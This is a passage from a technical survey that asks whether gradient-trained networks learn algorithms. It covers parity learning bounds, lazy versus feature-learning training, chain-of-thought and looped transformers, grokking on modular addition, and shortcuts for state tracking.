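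Shoshani and Shamir point out two gaps in the general bound. It assumes that an adversary could choose the errors in the gradients, whereas real gradients have random errors or none. It also shows that every algorithm fails on some parity but does not identify which, so it can't explain why networks fail on the parity of all the bits. Their own theorem closes both gaps, but only for one kind of network and one kind of gradient descent.

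For functions of a few bits, Abbe and colleagues find that the number of steps SGD needs matches the lower bound for correlational queries, which return only averages of the label multiplied by a function of the input. In that setting, an ordinary network does about as well as any method that relies on such correlations. Some theorems, however, show that neural networks can learn anything any efficient algorithm can. Goel's row below refers to one of these theorems.

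| Learner | Parity of all n bits | Parity of k bits | Staircase on k bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kernel method | At least (1 − ε)·2ⁿ examples | On the order of nᵏ examples | On the order of nᵏ examples |
| Gradient descent on ordinary networks | Exponentially many steps in n | About n^(k−1) steps (conjectured, k ≥ 2) | About n steps |
| Goel and colleagues' network | About n examples | About n examples | Theorem covers only yes-or-no answers |

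These universality theorems do not contradict the lower bounds, because the networks in them differ from those engineers use. Abbe and Sandon (2020) start with a learning algorithm written as a circuit of logical operations, and choose initial weights that make SGD run that circuit. Such a network can learn parities by Gaussian elimination. But Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* that the algorithm is in the network before training starts, so training doesn't discover it.

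Goel and colleagues wanted a network that finds the algorithm itself. Their network applies the same small filter at every position of a grid and at every layer. Because the filter is shared, the number of weights needed to describe a computation depends only on the size of the program, however long the computation runs. The grid holds the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and each application of the filter carries out one step of the machine.

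The filter's weights are random draws from a finite set, which contains a setting for every program up to a given size. SGD then runs through the data once and stores each example in a separate row of a memory layer. To answer a new question, the network applies the filter's program to the stored examples and the new input. The procedure tests the program on a separate set of examples and repeats with new random weights until it finds a program that is good enough.

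For a program of fixed size, the chance of drawing it doesn't shrink as the number of bits or examples grows, so the network can learn parities in polynomial time. But the chance falls faster than exponentially as the program gets longer, and Goel and colleagues say the constants are far too large for practical use.

The theorem shows that a network with recurrent computation can contain and run an efficient learning algorithm. It does not support the idea that gradient descent can find one, because the filter's learning rate is zero and the search happens entirely through random restarts. Goel and colleagues list using SGD for more than memorisation as a future improvement.

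## Whether loops and programs can be built from such functions

Step 3 of the argument against learned algorithms is that loops and programs are not weighted sums of features. This is often true of a whole program, but a single step of the program can be a weighted sum. A model too simple to compute a function in one run may be able to compute it over many runs, using its earlier results as input.

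### What counts as program-like computation

A computation is program-like to the extent that it has several steps, later steps use the results of earlier ones, it stores a step once and runs it more than once, and its answers stay correct on inputs longer than any in the training data.

The parity of 30 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A lookup table can store the answer for each of the 2³⁰ inputs. A loop can keep one bit, start it at 0, and flip it whenever the next input bit is 1. A feedforward network would have to store this loop unrolled, as 30 copies of the step, each with its own weights. A network of fixed depth can also count all the ones at once and check whether the count is odd. This is a shortcut solution, a shallow parallel computation that gives the same answers as a step-by-step procedure on inputs of limited length.

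| | Several steps | Later steps use earlier results | One step stored and reused | Works on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No | No |
| Unrolled loop | Yes | Yes | No | No, there is no 31st copy |
| Fixed-depth shortcut | A few | Yes | Not across layers | Only as far as its check for odd counts extends |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four give identical answers on strings of 30 bits, so we can't tell from accuracy on such strings which one a network has learned. We have to try longer strings or look inside the network. Success on longer strings isn't enough either, since a model that only copies the first bit of its input works at any length.

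### Three ways a program could enter

A function that is linear in fixed features can in principle include a loop or program, since any program can be a feature. Wide recurrent networks in the lazy regime even start with random loops. But the right program would have to be among the features before the task is known, which is unlikely for a target such as a parity of many bits.

Training can compose features across layers by changing the lower layers so that they supply intermediate results to the upper ones, as it does with staircase functions. Loops and programs are therefore excluded only in the lazy regime, although the network's depth always limits the number of steps.

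A program can be built by applying a simple step repeatedly. The step can be linear in a short list of fixed features, and training can stay lazy. The repetition comes from a recurrent architecture or from feeding a model's output back in as input. Step 3 does not account for this case.

### A loop made from three features

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It satisfies

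s XOR x = s + x − 2sx.

If both bits are 1, for example, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The right-hand side is linear in the three features s, x and sx, with weights 1, 1 and −2. To compute parity, start from s₀ = 0 and repeat

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 2sₜ₋₁xₜ.

After 30 steps, s₃₀ is the parity of the 30 bits. On uniformly random inputs, this parity is uncorrelated with every function of fewer than 30 of them, because whatever values the other bits have, the missing bit makes the parity 0 or 1 equally often. A weighted sum of features that each depend on at most 29 bits is therefore no better than a constant guess. If we multiply out the loop into a single sum of products of the inputs, it has 2³⁰ − 1 terms, more than a billion. (If we write the bits as +1 and −1 instead, one product of all 30 is enough, but then that product has to be on the list.)

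The loop gets by with three weights because repeating a linear model doesn't give a linear model. Write the step as a·s + b·x + c·s·x. Starting from zero, two steps give

s₂ = ab·x₁ + b·x₂ + bc·x₁x₂,

where the weights already multiply one another. After 30 steps, some terms contain products of 30 weights. So each step is linear in its weights while the whole loop is far from it.

A real model would learn weights that are slightly off, and the errors would build up. A small change in s changes the next s by the same amount, up or down, so the loop never shrinks an error. If each step adds an error of 0.02, the total could reach 0.6 after 30 steps, enough to change the answer. Rounding s to 0 or 1 after every step prevents this.

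The example refutes step 3 as a claim about what can be built from simple features. It doesn't show that training would build this program, since we chose the stored bit, the feature sx and the loop by hand.

### Linear models that write down their steps

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens. A chain of thought is a series of tokens that a model writes before its answer. The model reads these tokens back, so they can store intermediate results.

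Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, asked how much a very simple model could do this way. His linear predictor for bits takes a weighted sum of all the bits so far and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, otherwise 0. Such a predictor famously can't compute XOR in one step. With one intermediate token it can:

- Write a = 1 if s + x ≥ 2, otherwise a = 0.
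- Write 1 if s + x − 2a ≥ 1, otherwise 0.

The token a equals sx, so the model has written out the feature it was missing. Choosing a definite token also acts as rounding. Without it, the two weighted sums would combine into a single weighted sum, and the second would add nothing.

Malach proves that a linear predictor can compute any circuit of threshold gates by writing one token for each gate. Such circuits can imitate any program with a number of gates polynomial in its running time, so linear predictors can compute anything a computer can compute efficiently. They can also learn to do this from worked solutions, because these supply the correct earlier tokens, and predicting each new token is then an ordinary linear classification problem.

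The proof doesn't show that the model discovers the program, because the worked solutions come from a model that already runs it. The predictor at each position also has its own weights, so the result is an unrolled loop that composes functions but doesn't reuse them. Malach also trained an MLP with 775 million weights and no attention layers on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of new products completely right, the same as a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained for arithmetic. But the test numbers also had four digits, so the experiment didn't test whether the MLP could multiply longer ones.

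*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) bears more directly on step 3, because it studies networks whose tangent kernel stays constant. The networks have two layers and infinite width, and run inside a loop that feeds in a list of bits, rounds the output, and feeds the result back in. For binary addition, the list contains the two numbers and the carries. Each training example shows one local rule, such as what to write and carry when both bits at a position are 1.

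The trained network's average prediction is a weighted sum of the answers in the training examples. Rules that match the current state get a positive weight, and the rest get a small negative weight or none. The sign of each output bit is therefore correct if not too many unmatched rules set the same bit. Addition can tolerate up to three such conflicts and never has more than one. A single network's prediction also includes a random term from its initial weights, so Back de Luca and colleagues average the predictions of many networks. They prove that this average, rounded at each step, adds correctly with high probability. For 10-bit numbers, 40 training examples are enough to cover about a million possible sums.

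The same method covers multiplication and an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is negative. Repeating this instruction is enough to run any program. The network learns to execute the instruction, but it receives the program as part of its input. The training data must also present every local rule separately, encoded so that the examples are perpendicular. Longer numbers need a larger input layer and retraining, so the method fails the fourth criterion. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes the same approach to graph algorithms and reports that performance declines as more instructions conflict.

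So even when step 1 of the argument is exactly true, fixed features can provide the steps of a program, but not the loop, which the researchers added themselves.

### What written steps and loops add to transformers

A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers. Earlier theorems showed that it can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how this limit changes when the transformer may write intermediate tokens. The table gives their results for inputs of length n.

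| Tokens before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory of order log n |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The XOR loop is an automaton with two states. It computes parity, which is in TC⁰ because threshold gates can count, so a transformer doesn't strictly need written steps for it. Following five cups through a long series of swaps is harder. An automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can do it, but computer scientists conjecture that no fixed-depth threshold circuit can do it for series of every length.

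In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. This requires an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the normalisation inside each layer. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, so a short chain of thought can't replace a long computation.

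*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers that answer immediately, without a chain of thought, inside TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that written steps let a constant-depth transformer solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

A transformer can also repeat a step without writing anything if it is looped, meaning that it passes its input through the same block of layers several times before answering. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that one layer can compute the parity of n bits in about log₂ n loops. It combines neighbouring bits into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, so 30 bits take five loops instead of 30 steps. The same construction solves the cup problem and any other problem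 whose moves form a finite group. But parts of the layer have to grow with log n, so a network of fixed size handles only inputs up to some length.

A looped transformer with a few extra layers can also provably imitate m steps of another transformer's chain of thought in m loops. Using the same weights in every loop does surprisingly little to limit what the network can express. A transformer with R distinct layers, repeated in any order, is equivalent to a single looped layer roughly R times as large.

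### How a model could learn the step

All the results on transformers so far say only that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them depends heavily on what the training data show. In the XOR example, suppose that the data include the stored bit after every step. Fitting a, b and c is then ordinary linear regression, and one worked solution of the string 101 is enough:

| Stored bit | Input bit | Next stored bit | What it determines |
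|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b + c = 0, so c = −2 |

With these weights, the loop computes the parity of strings of any length, after training on a single string of three bits.

Now suppose that the data give only the final parity of 30-bit strings. On random inputs, the covariance of the loop's output with the parity is b·(−c/2)²⁹ times what it would be with the correct weights. At b = 1 and c = −1, which is halfway from zero to the correct value, this factor is about two billionths. The rest of the average squared error would be the same if the labels were coin flips, so the gradient contains almost no information about parity, and gradient descent has trouble finding the correct weights. The final answers still contain enough information to find a working loop. We could try every combination of the three weights from −3 to 3 in steps of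 0.1, which makes 226,981 loops, and a few dozen examples would be enough to recognise one that works.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that training on intermediate steps can make it much easier to learn the parity of an unknown set of k bits out of d. Their one-layer transformer multiplies bits, written as +1 and −1, in pairs, then multiplies the products in pairs, until one product remains. It can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if the training loss covers every intermediate product and the model receives the correct earlier products as input. If the data include only the final answer for each input and k grows in proportion to d, no method that relies on slightly inaccurate gradients can learn the parity in a polynomial number of steps.

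Worked solutions put the intermediate products into the target, as in a staircase function, so each new target is the product of two values the model already has instead of k unknown bits. Kim and Suzuki also made the task easier by building the two-bit product into the network's fixed feedforward layer, so training only has to learn which two positions to combine at each point. The negative result, like the general bound for parities, assumes adversarial errors in the gradients.

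The paper also covers an intermediate case, in which the model has to continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. It can still learn the parity in a logarithmic number of updates if additional data allow it to check those steps.

Reusing the same step also means that fewer examples are enough to guarantee low error. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies predictors that, unlike Malach's, use the same weights for every token. Repeating a step can produce much more complicated functions without increasing the number of possible functions. If a, b and c can each take 1,000 values, there are a billion possible steps and therefore at most a billion loops of any given length. For a class of this size, the paper's general bound guarantees at most 1% error with 99% confidence from about 5,000 examples. If each of 30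 steps had its own weights, the same formula gives about 125,000. So a loop can add programs to the effective hypothesis class while keeping the class small.

That bound covers only how many examples are enough, and it assumes that someone can find a loop that fits them. Finding one is easy for a linear threshold predictor that reads the last d bits if the data include worked solutions. Every token is then another example for the same linear classifier, and a standard algorithm finds the weights in polynomial time. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the data contain only final answers, and certain widely accepted cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time learning algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing on all such loops, whether or not it uses gradient descent. This result doesn't apply to the XOR loop, which has so few weights that trial and error can find them.

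A predictor that reads only the last d bits also has at most d bits of memory. Joshi and colleagues therefore construct another class, in which each token records a Turing machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Given worked solutions, a learner using this class can learn a program in time polynomial in the program's running time, and the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the program's length. The predictor has to look back for the last symbol written at the machine's current position, and they remark that attention arises naturally from this.

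Transformers can learn some tasks without worked solutions. Saunshi and colleagues trained small transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers from questions and answers alone. One layer looped 12 times got at least 99.6% of the sums right, while the same layer used once got practically none. An ordinary 12-layer transformer got 100%, with 12 times as many weights. Addition is probably easier to learn than parity because every number in the list affects the size of the total, so the answer gives some information about each one. The training set also included sums of only two or four numbers. No test sum was longer than the longest in training.

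They also tested a way to encourage reuse without imposing a loop. While training a 24-layer language model with a billion weights, they added a term to the loss that rewarded similar weights in successive blocks of four layers. The blocks became almost identical, and the model's average score on math word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4, while its ability to predict text hardly changed. So gradient descent may not have to find the same operation separately in every layer, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the repeated blocks to run a loop.

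Worked solutions also need to be detailed enough for gradient descent to learn each step. Malach shows that if each written token may be the parity of up to k earlier bits, a parity of n bits takes about n/k tokens, but each token becomes exponentially harder to learn by gradient descent as k grows. Among 30 bits, there are 435 possible pairs but about 30 million possible groups of ten. If a worked solution skips most of the steps, each remaining step is itself a hard parity problem.

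Even training on detailed solutions doesn't guarantee correct answers on longer inputs. The XOR loop works on longer inputs because each step uses only the stored bit and the next input bit, wherever they are in the string. Kim and Suzuki's transformer learns which positions to combine, so it learns nothing about positions beyond the ones it trained on. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) claims to prove that transformers can learn from a chain of thought in a way that extends to longer problems.

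## Arithmetic and state tracking inside trained networks

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With modulus 12, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. A network can learn the task by memorising answers, reweighting fixed features or finding a general rule. The task is small enough for researchers to check which it did.

### An algorithm read off the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement called grokking.

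They then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It combines the two inputs by the usual trigonometric identities,

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

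The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so their cosines and sines are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the position of 1. The answer 1 scores 1, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1.

With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6.

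This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. A formula can fit well without describing what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of a network to see what changes. They replaced 433 of the 512 units in the MLP layer with simple expressions, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by 3% and didn't change accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, but removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. So the network relies on the formula, and the rest of what it computes makes its answers slightly worse.

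### Other algorithms for the same task

Not every network that learns modular addition uses this algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the Clock and describe an alternative, the Pizza. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention held constant. The Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do. With constant attention, the networks learned the Pizza, which needs only absolute values, and ReLU units compute those easily.

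The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. For 10 and 3 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint is at (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°. For 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score for c is

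|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

This makes the Pizza algorithm fail for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores for a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

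Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Stronger attention led to the Clock and weaker attention to the Pizza, with a sharp transition between them. But among the transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained. Their criterion for a circle was strict, and many of these networks had weakened attention, so the low percentages don't contradict Nanda and colleagues, who found broadly similar results for other depths and moduli. But we can't infer a network's algorithm from its perfect accuracy.

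Networks trained on modular addition may share a common description at a higher level. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) cites a claim by McCracken and colleagues that MLPs and transformers trained on this task all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem identifies a number by its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

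### What a fixed kernel misses

These networks receive each number as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the number. The encoding contains no information about order, so 4 is no closer to 5 than to 90. In a very wide network at the start of training, the tangent kernel between two input pairs depends only on whether they share their first number, their second number, both or neither.

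This is a severe restriction. For a pair (a, b) that was not in the training data, no training pair shares both numbers. The kernel's score for an answer c therefore has the form

A(a) + B(b),

one term that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. But whether a + b equals c depends on both numbers together. For every a, exactly one of the 113 values of b gives the sum c, so knowing a alone doesn't help, and neither does knowing b alone. Over the whole addition table, the best approximation of this form is the constant 1/113, which explains none of the variance.

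The kernel's similarity measure is even misleading, because the training pairs most similar to (3, 4) are those that share one number with it, such as (3, 5) or (9, 4), and none of them can have the same answer as (3, 4). This may be why networks that have only memorised their training pairs can get almost every new pair wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the error of kernels that treat all relabellings of the numbers alike. For such a kernel, learning modular addition is exactly as hard as learning any scrambled version of the addition table. Unless the kernel is trained on at least a certain fraction of all pairs, its squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero. This fraction does not shrink as the modulus grows.

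Ordinary training of the network studied by Mohamadi and colleagues has the same symmetry, so it would learn a scrambled table as easily as the real one. This symmetry makes the task hard only when the features cannot change. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network that fits its training data confidently while keeping its largest weight small can generalise from about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The fraction it needs therefore halves when the modulus p becomes eight times larger. In their experiments, gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight found networks that generalised.

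The lower bound is for squared error. A model with a large squared error could still rank the right answer highest, as with the ensemble of random features discussed earlier, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a kernel can do so here. The bound also does not apply to kernels whose features already reflect the order of the numbers.

### Learning the features without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, showed that learning the right features is enough, even without a neural network or gradient descent. They used the Recursive Feature Machine described earlier, which updates a kernel machine's features after each fit.

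On addition modulo 61, the model fitted the training data perfectly in every round. For the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed, and then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. The delay looks like grokking in a network, but the training loss was zero throughout, so a further drop in training loss can't have caused the rise in accuracy.

The features had been improving all along. The method stores them in a matrix, and the part that connects the first number to the second gradually became circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place. For modulus 4, for example, such a matrix could be

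| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| a = 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Each entry in the matrix depends only on the difference between a and b or, in a mirror-image version, only on their sum. The matrix therefore contains the order of the numbers, which the original encoding lacked. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the learned matrix was from this pattern, and the distance fell almost steadily during the rounds in which test accuracy did not improve.

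They then gave an ordinary kernel machine inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix, and it learned the task without updating any features. It did better than the Recursive Feature Machine that learned such a matrix. So fixed features are enough for modular addition if they contain the cyclic order, and almost any circulant matrix supplies it. The same transformation helped neural networks. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, a network with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while one with ordinary inputs hadn't reached it after 3,000.

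| Learner | Features | Result on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that treats all numbers alike | Fixed | Large squared error unless it sees a fixed fraction of all pairs |
| Kernel with random circulant features | Fixed, but contain the cyclic order | Generalises without a delay |
| Recursive Feature Machine | Change after every fit | Fits the training data at once, generalises after several more rounds |
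| Neural network | Change during training | Often memorises first and generalises much later |

The networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained also developed circulant features. These features are mathematically connected to the Clock because sine and cosine waves are the directions that a circulant matrix only stretches or rotates. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes exactly the trigonometric algorithm. However, their proof assumes that the training data contain every possible pair. It also gives each answer its own feature matrix, which the Recursive Feature Machine doesn't do.

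Multiplication has the same hidden structure. Modulo 5, the powers 2¹, 2², 2³ and 2⁴ are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so multiplying 4 by 3 means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 2⁵. The powers repeat every four exponents, so 2⁵ equals 2¹ = 2, which is 12 modulo 5. When Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by these exponents, the features learned for multiplication were circulant too.

### Why generalisation comes late

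If early training behaves like a fixed kernel, a network should first fit its examples with unsuitable features and generalise only once the features have changed. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose this as the explanation of grokking. ("Rich" is another word for training with feature learning.)

They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α, since a larger α makes training lazier. For the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, changing α alone could lengthen the delay or make it disappear. The effect also appeared in networks trained on handwritten digits.

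Kumar and colleagues analysed a simpler case, a two-layer network learning the square of its input's component along one hidden direction. Its units respond mostly linearly, with a small quadratic part. At first the network fits the training data with a linear function of the input, which is useless for this task and raises the test error. Later its weights turn towards the hidden direction and the test error falls. Networks with a smaller quadratic part started with worse features and took longer to generalise, but their final test error was lower because they had to learn better features.

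Delayed generalisation also requires an intermediate amount of data. The network never generalises if it has too few examples, and if it has plenty, the training and test errors fall together because it can't fit so many examples without learning the rule.

Measurements of the tangent kernel support this explanation. In networks that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on modular addition, the kernel barely changed until the networks had fitted the training data, and changed far more afterwards. Starting from smaller weights removed the delay, because the weights then had to grow a lot before the network could fit even the training data. So on this task, dsj's claim that networks are effectively linear in their weights holds while the network memorises the training data but fails while it learns to add.

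Weight decay complicates the picture. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. They divide training into three phases:

| Passes through the data | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The trigonometric algorithm develops while test loss stays high |
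| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Weight decay removes the memorised answers and test loss suddenly falls |

The algorithm therefore forms gradually before the sudden improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such work, also describes an account in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours whichever produces its answers more efficiently. Experiments later confirmed two related effects that this account predicted.

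Kumar and colleagues trained a small MLP on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent with no weight decay. The network grokked even though its weights grew overall, so shrinking weights can't explain that case. Weight decay may instead be one of several things that push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formalizes this view. In its account, training quickly reaches the lazy solution. Then, with the training data already fitted, it drifts slowly towards a solution with better features.

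### Does a sum of waves count as an algorithm?

In the final step of the Clock, the score of each answer c is a weighted sum of ten features, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for each of the five frequencies w. The weights are proportional to cos(wc) and sin(wc). The network's output is therefore linear in these features, but this describes only the last layer.

The rest of the network computes those features. It turns each number into angles, multiplies sines and cosines, and passes the products on. The Clock meets some of the earlier criteria for program-like computation. It has several steps, later steps use the results of earlier ones, and it reuses the same table of angles for both inputs. But it doesn't repeat an operation on a stored state, and it doesn't work on longer inputs because the network has no place for a third number.

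The Clock is therefore an algorithm in the sense of a short procedure that gives correct answers for pairs the network never saw, though it has no loop. It refutes the claim that gradient descent can't find algorithms because networks compute sums of features, but it doesn't show whether training finds long or repeated computations.

The Clock algorithm could easily be turned into a loop that keeps a running total modulo 113 for a list of any length. The loop would store the cosine and sine of the current angle as its state, and each new number would rotate that state further. This would make it a finite automaton with 113 states. Transformers also have another way to imitate automata.

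### Tracking a state without stepping through it

The obvious way to find the state of a switch controlled by the commands "on", "off" and "toggle" is to process the commands one at a time. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that a transformer can find the state after 1,000 commands in a single pass through far fewer than 1,000 layers.

One way is to treat each command as a table that gives the next state for each current state. Two such tables combine into one. "Toggle" followed by "toggle" leaves the switch as it was, and "toggle" followed by "on" always turns it on. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so the network can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds reduce the 1,000 tables to one. The looped transformer of Saunshi and colleagues used the same method to compute parity.

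The network can use an even shorter method for the switch, which is to find the last "on" or "off" and check whether the number of toggles after it is odd. This takes the same few steps however long the list is. Krohn–Rhodes theory, the general theory behind such shortcuts, breaks an automaton into a chain of simpler ones, where each one's input may depend on the states of those before it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that if a block of layers can imitate each simple automaton, a transformer can imitate the whole chain by stacking the blocks, with a lookup table between them that turns the states found so far into the next block's input.

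These constructions show only that suitable weights exist, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* also reports that gradient-based training finds such shortcuts in practice. This is evidence against the broad form of step 4 of the argument, because combining tables is a real procedure that builds on intermediate results.

Longer inputs can expose the difference between such a shortcut and a loop. Ten rounds of pairwise combination cover at most 1,024 commands, so a list of 2,048 needs an eleventh layer to perform another round. The shorter method depends on counting, which becomes harder with length. If attention measures the proportion of toggles, one more toggle changes that proportion by about 0.03 in a list of 30 but by only 0.0003 in a list of 3,000. A check for odd counts that was accurate enough for the training data will start to fail on longer lists. A loop that has learned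 the correct step and stores its state exactly avoids both problems.

We should therefore expect a shortcut to lose accuracy beyond the training length. This drop doesn't show that the network merely memorised its examples, since a network that correctly combines tables in pairs also fails when a sequence needs more layers than it has.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) looks at which procedure language models use to predict where each of several objects ends up after a series of rearrangements, like cups shuffled on a table. The study trains some models on this task from scratch and fine-tunes others, then examines their internal computations.

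It describes two mechanisms. One is the pairwise combination just explained, applied to rearrangements instead of switch commands. Eight rearrangements become four after one round, two after the second and one after the third.

The other starts with a shortcut based on parity. Any rearrangement of cups is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the parity of a whole series depends only on how many of its rearrangements are odd. For five cups, knowing the parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible final orders. The model then combines the rearrangements in pairs to choose among the remaining 60. This combining step appears difficult for language models, according to the study.

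This second mechanism mixes a parity heuristic with an algorithm. We would underestimate how well the model tracks the cups if we found the heuristic and stopped looking, but overestimate it if we tested only questions that parity can settle, such as whether an order is possible at all.

### Whether layers build on one another

Pairwise combination works only if each layer uses the previous layer's results. Most deep networks, including transformers, have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Later layers can then act on both the original input and earlier results, so a network can have many layers without performing a long chain of operations.

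For two blocks g₁ and g₂, the output is

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x)).

If both blocks were linear, their output would expand into four terms, x + g₁(x) + g₂(x) + g₂(g₁(x)), and only the last would use both blocks in sequence. With 50 blocks, there would be 2⁵⁰ terms, and about 97% of them would use 18 to 32 blocks. Real blocks aren't linear, so the expansion is only suggestive.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) made this view well known. In an early test, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) compared image classifiers of equal size but different depth. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two versions of a 110-layer network had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. The paper presents this as support for the ensemble view, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the deep and shallow networks compute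 their answers in the same way. Recognising small photographs may also require few sequential steps.

If residual networks are ensembles of shallow ones, they look more like the broad sum of simple features in step 2 of the argument. However, Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, found that the ensemble consists mostly of paths shorter than half the network's depth at first, but becomes deeper as training progresses. They attribute this deepening to the way the network scales the output of its blocks.

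A simplified calculation shows how scaling can have this effect. Suppose passing through a block multiplies a path's contribution by s. A path through k blocks then has weight sᵏ, and the weighted average path length in a network of n blocks is n·s/(1 + s). With 50 blocks, the average is about 17 for s = 0.5, 25 for s = 1 and 33 for s = 2. We therefore can't tell how much sequential computation a trained network does just by counting the available paths.

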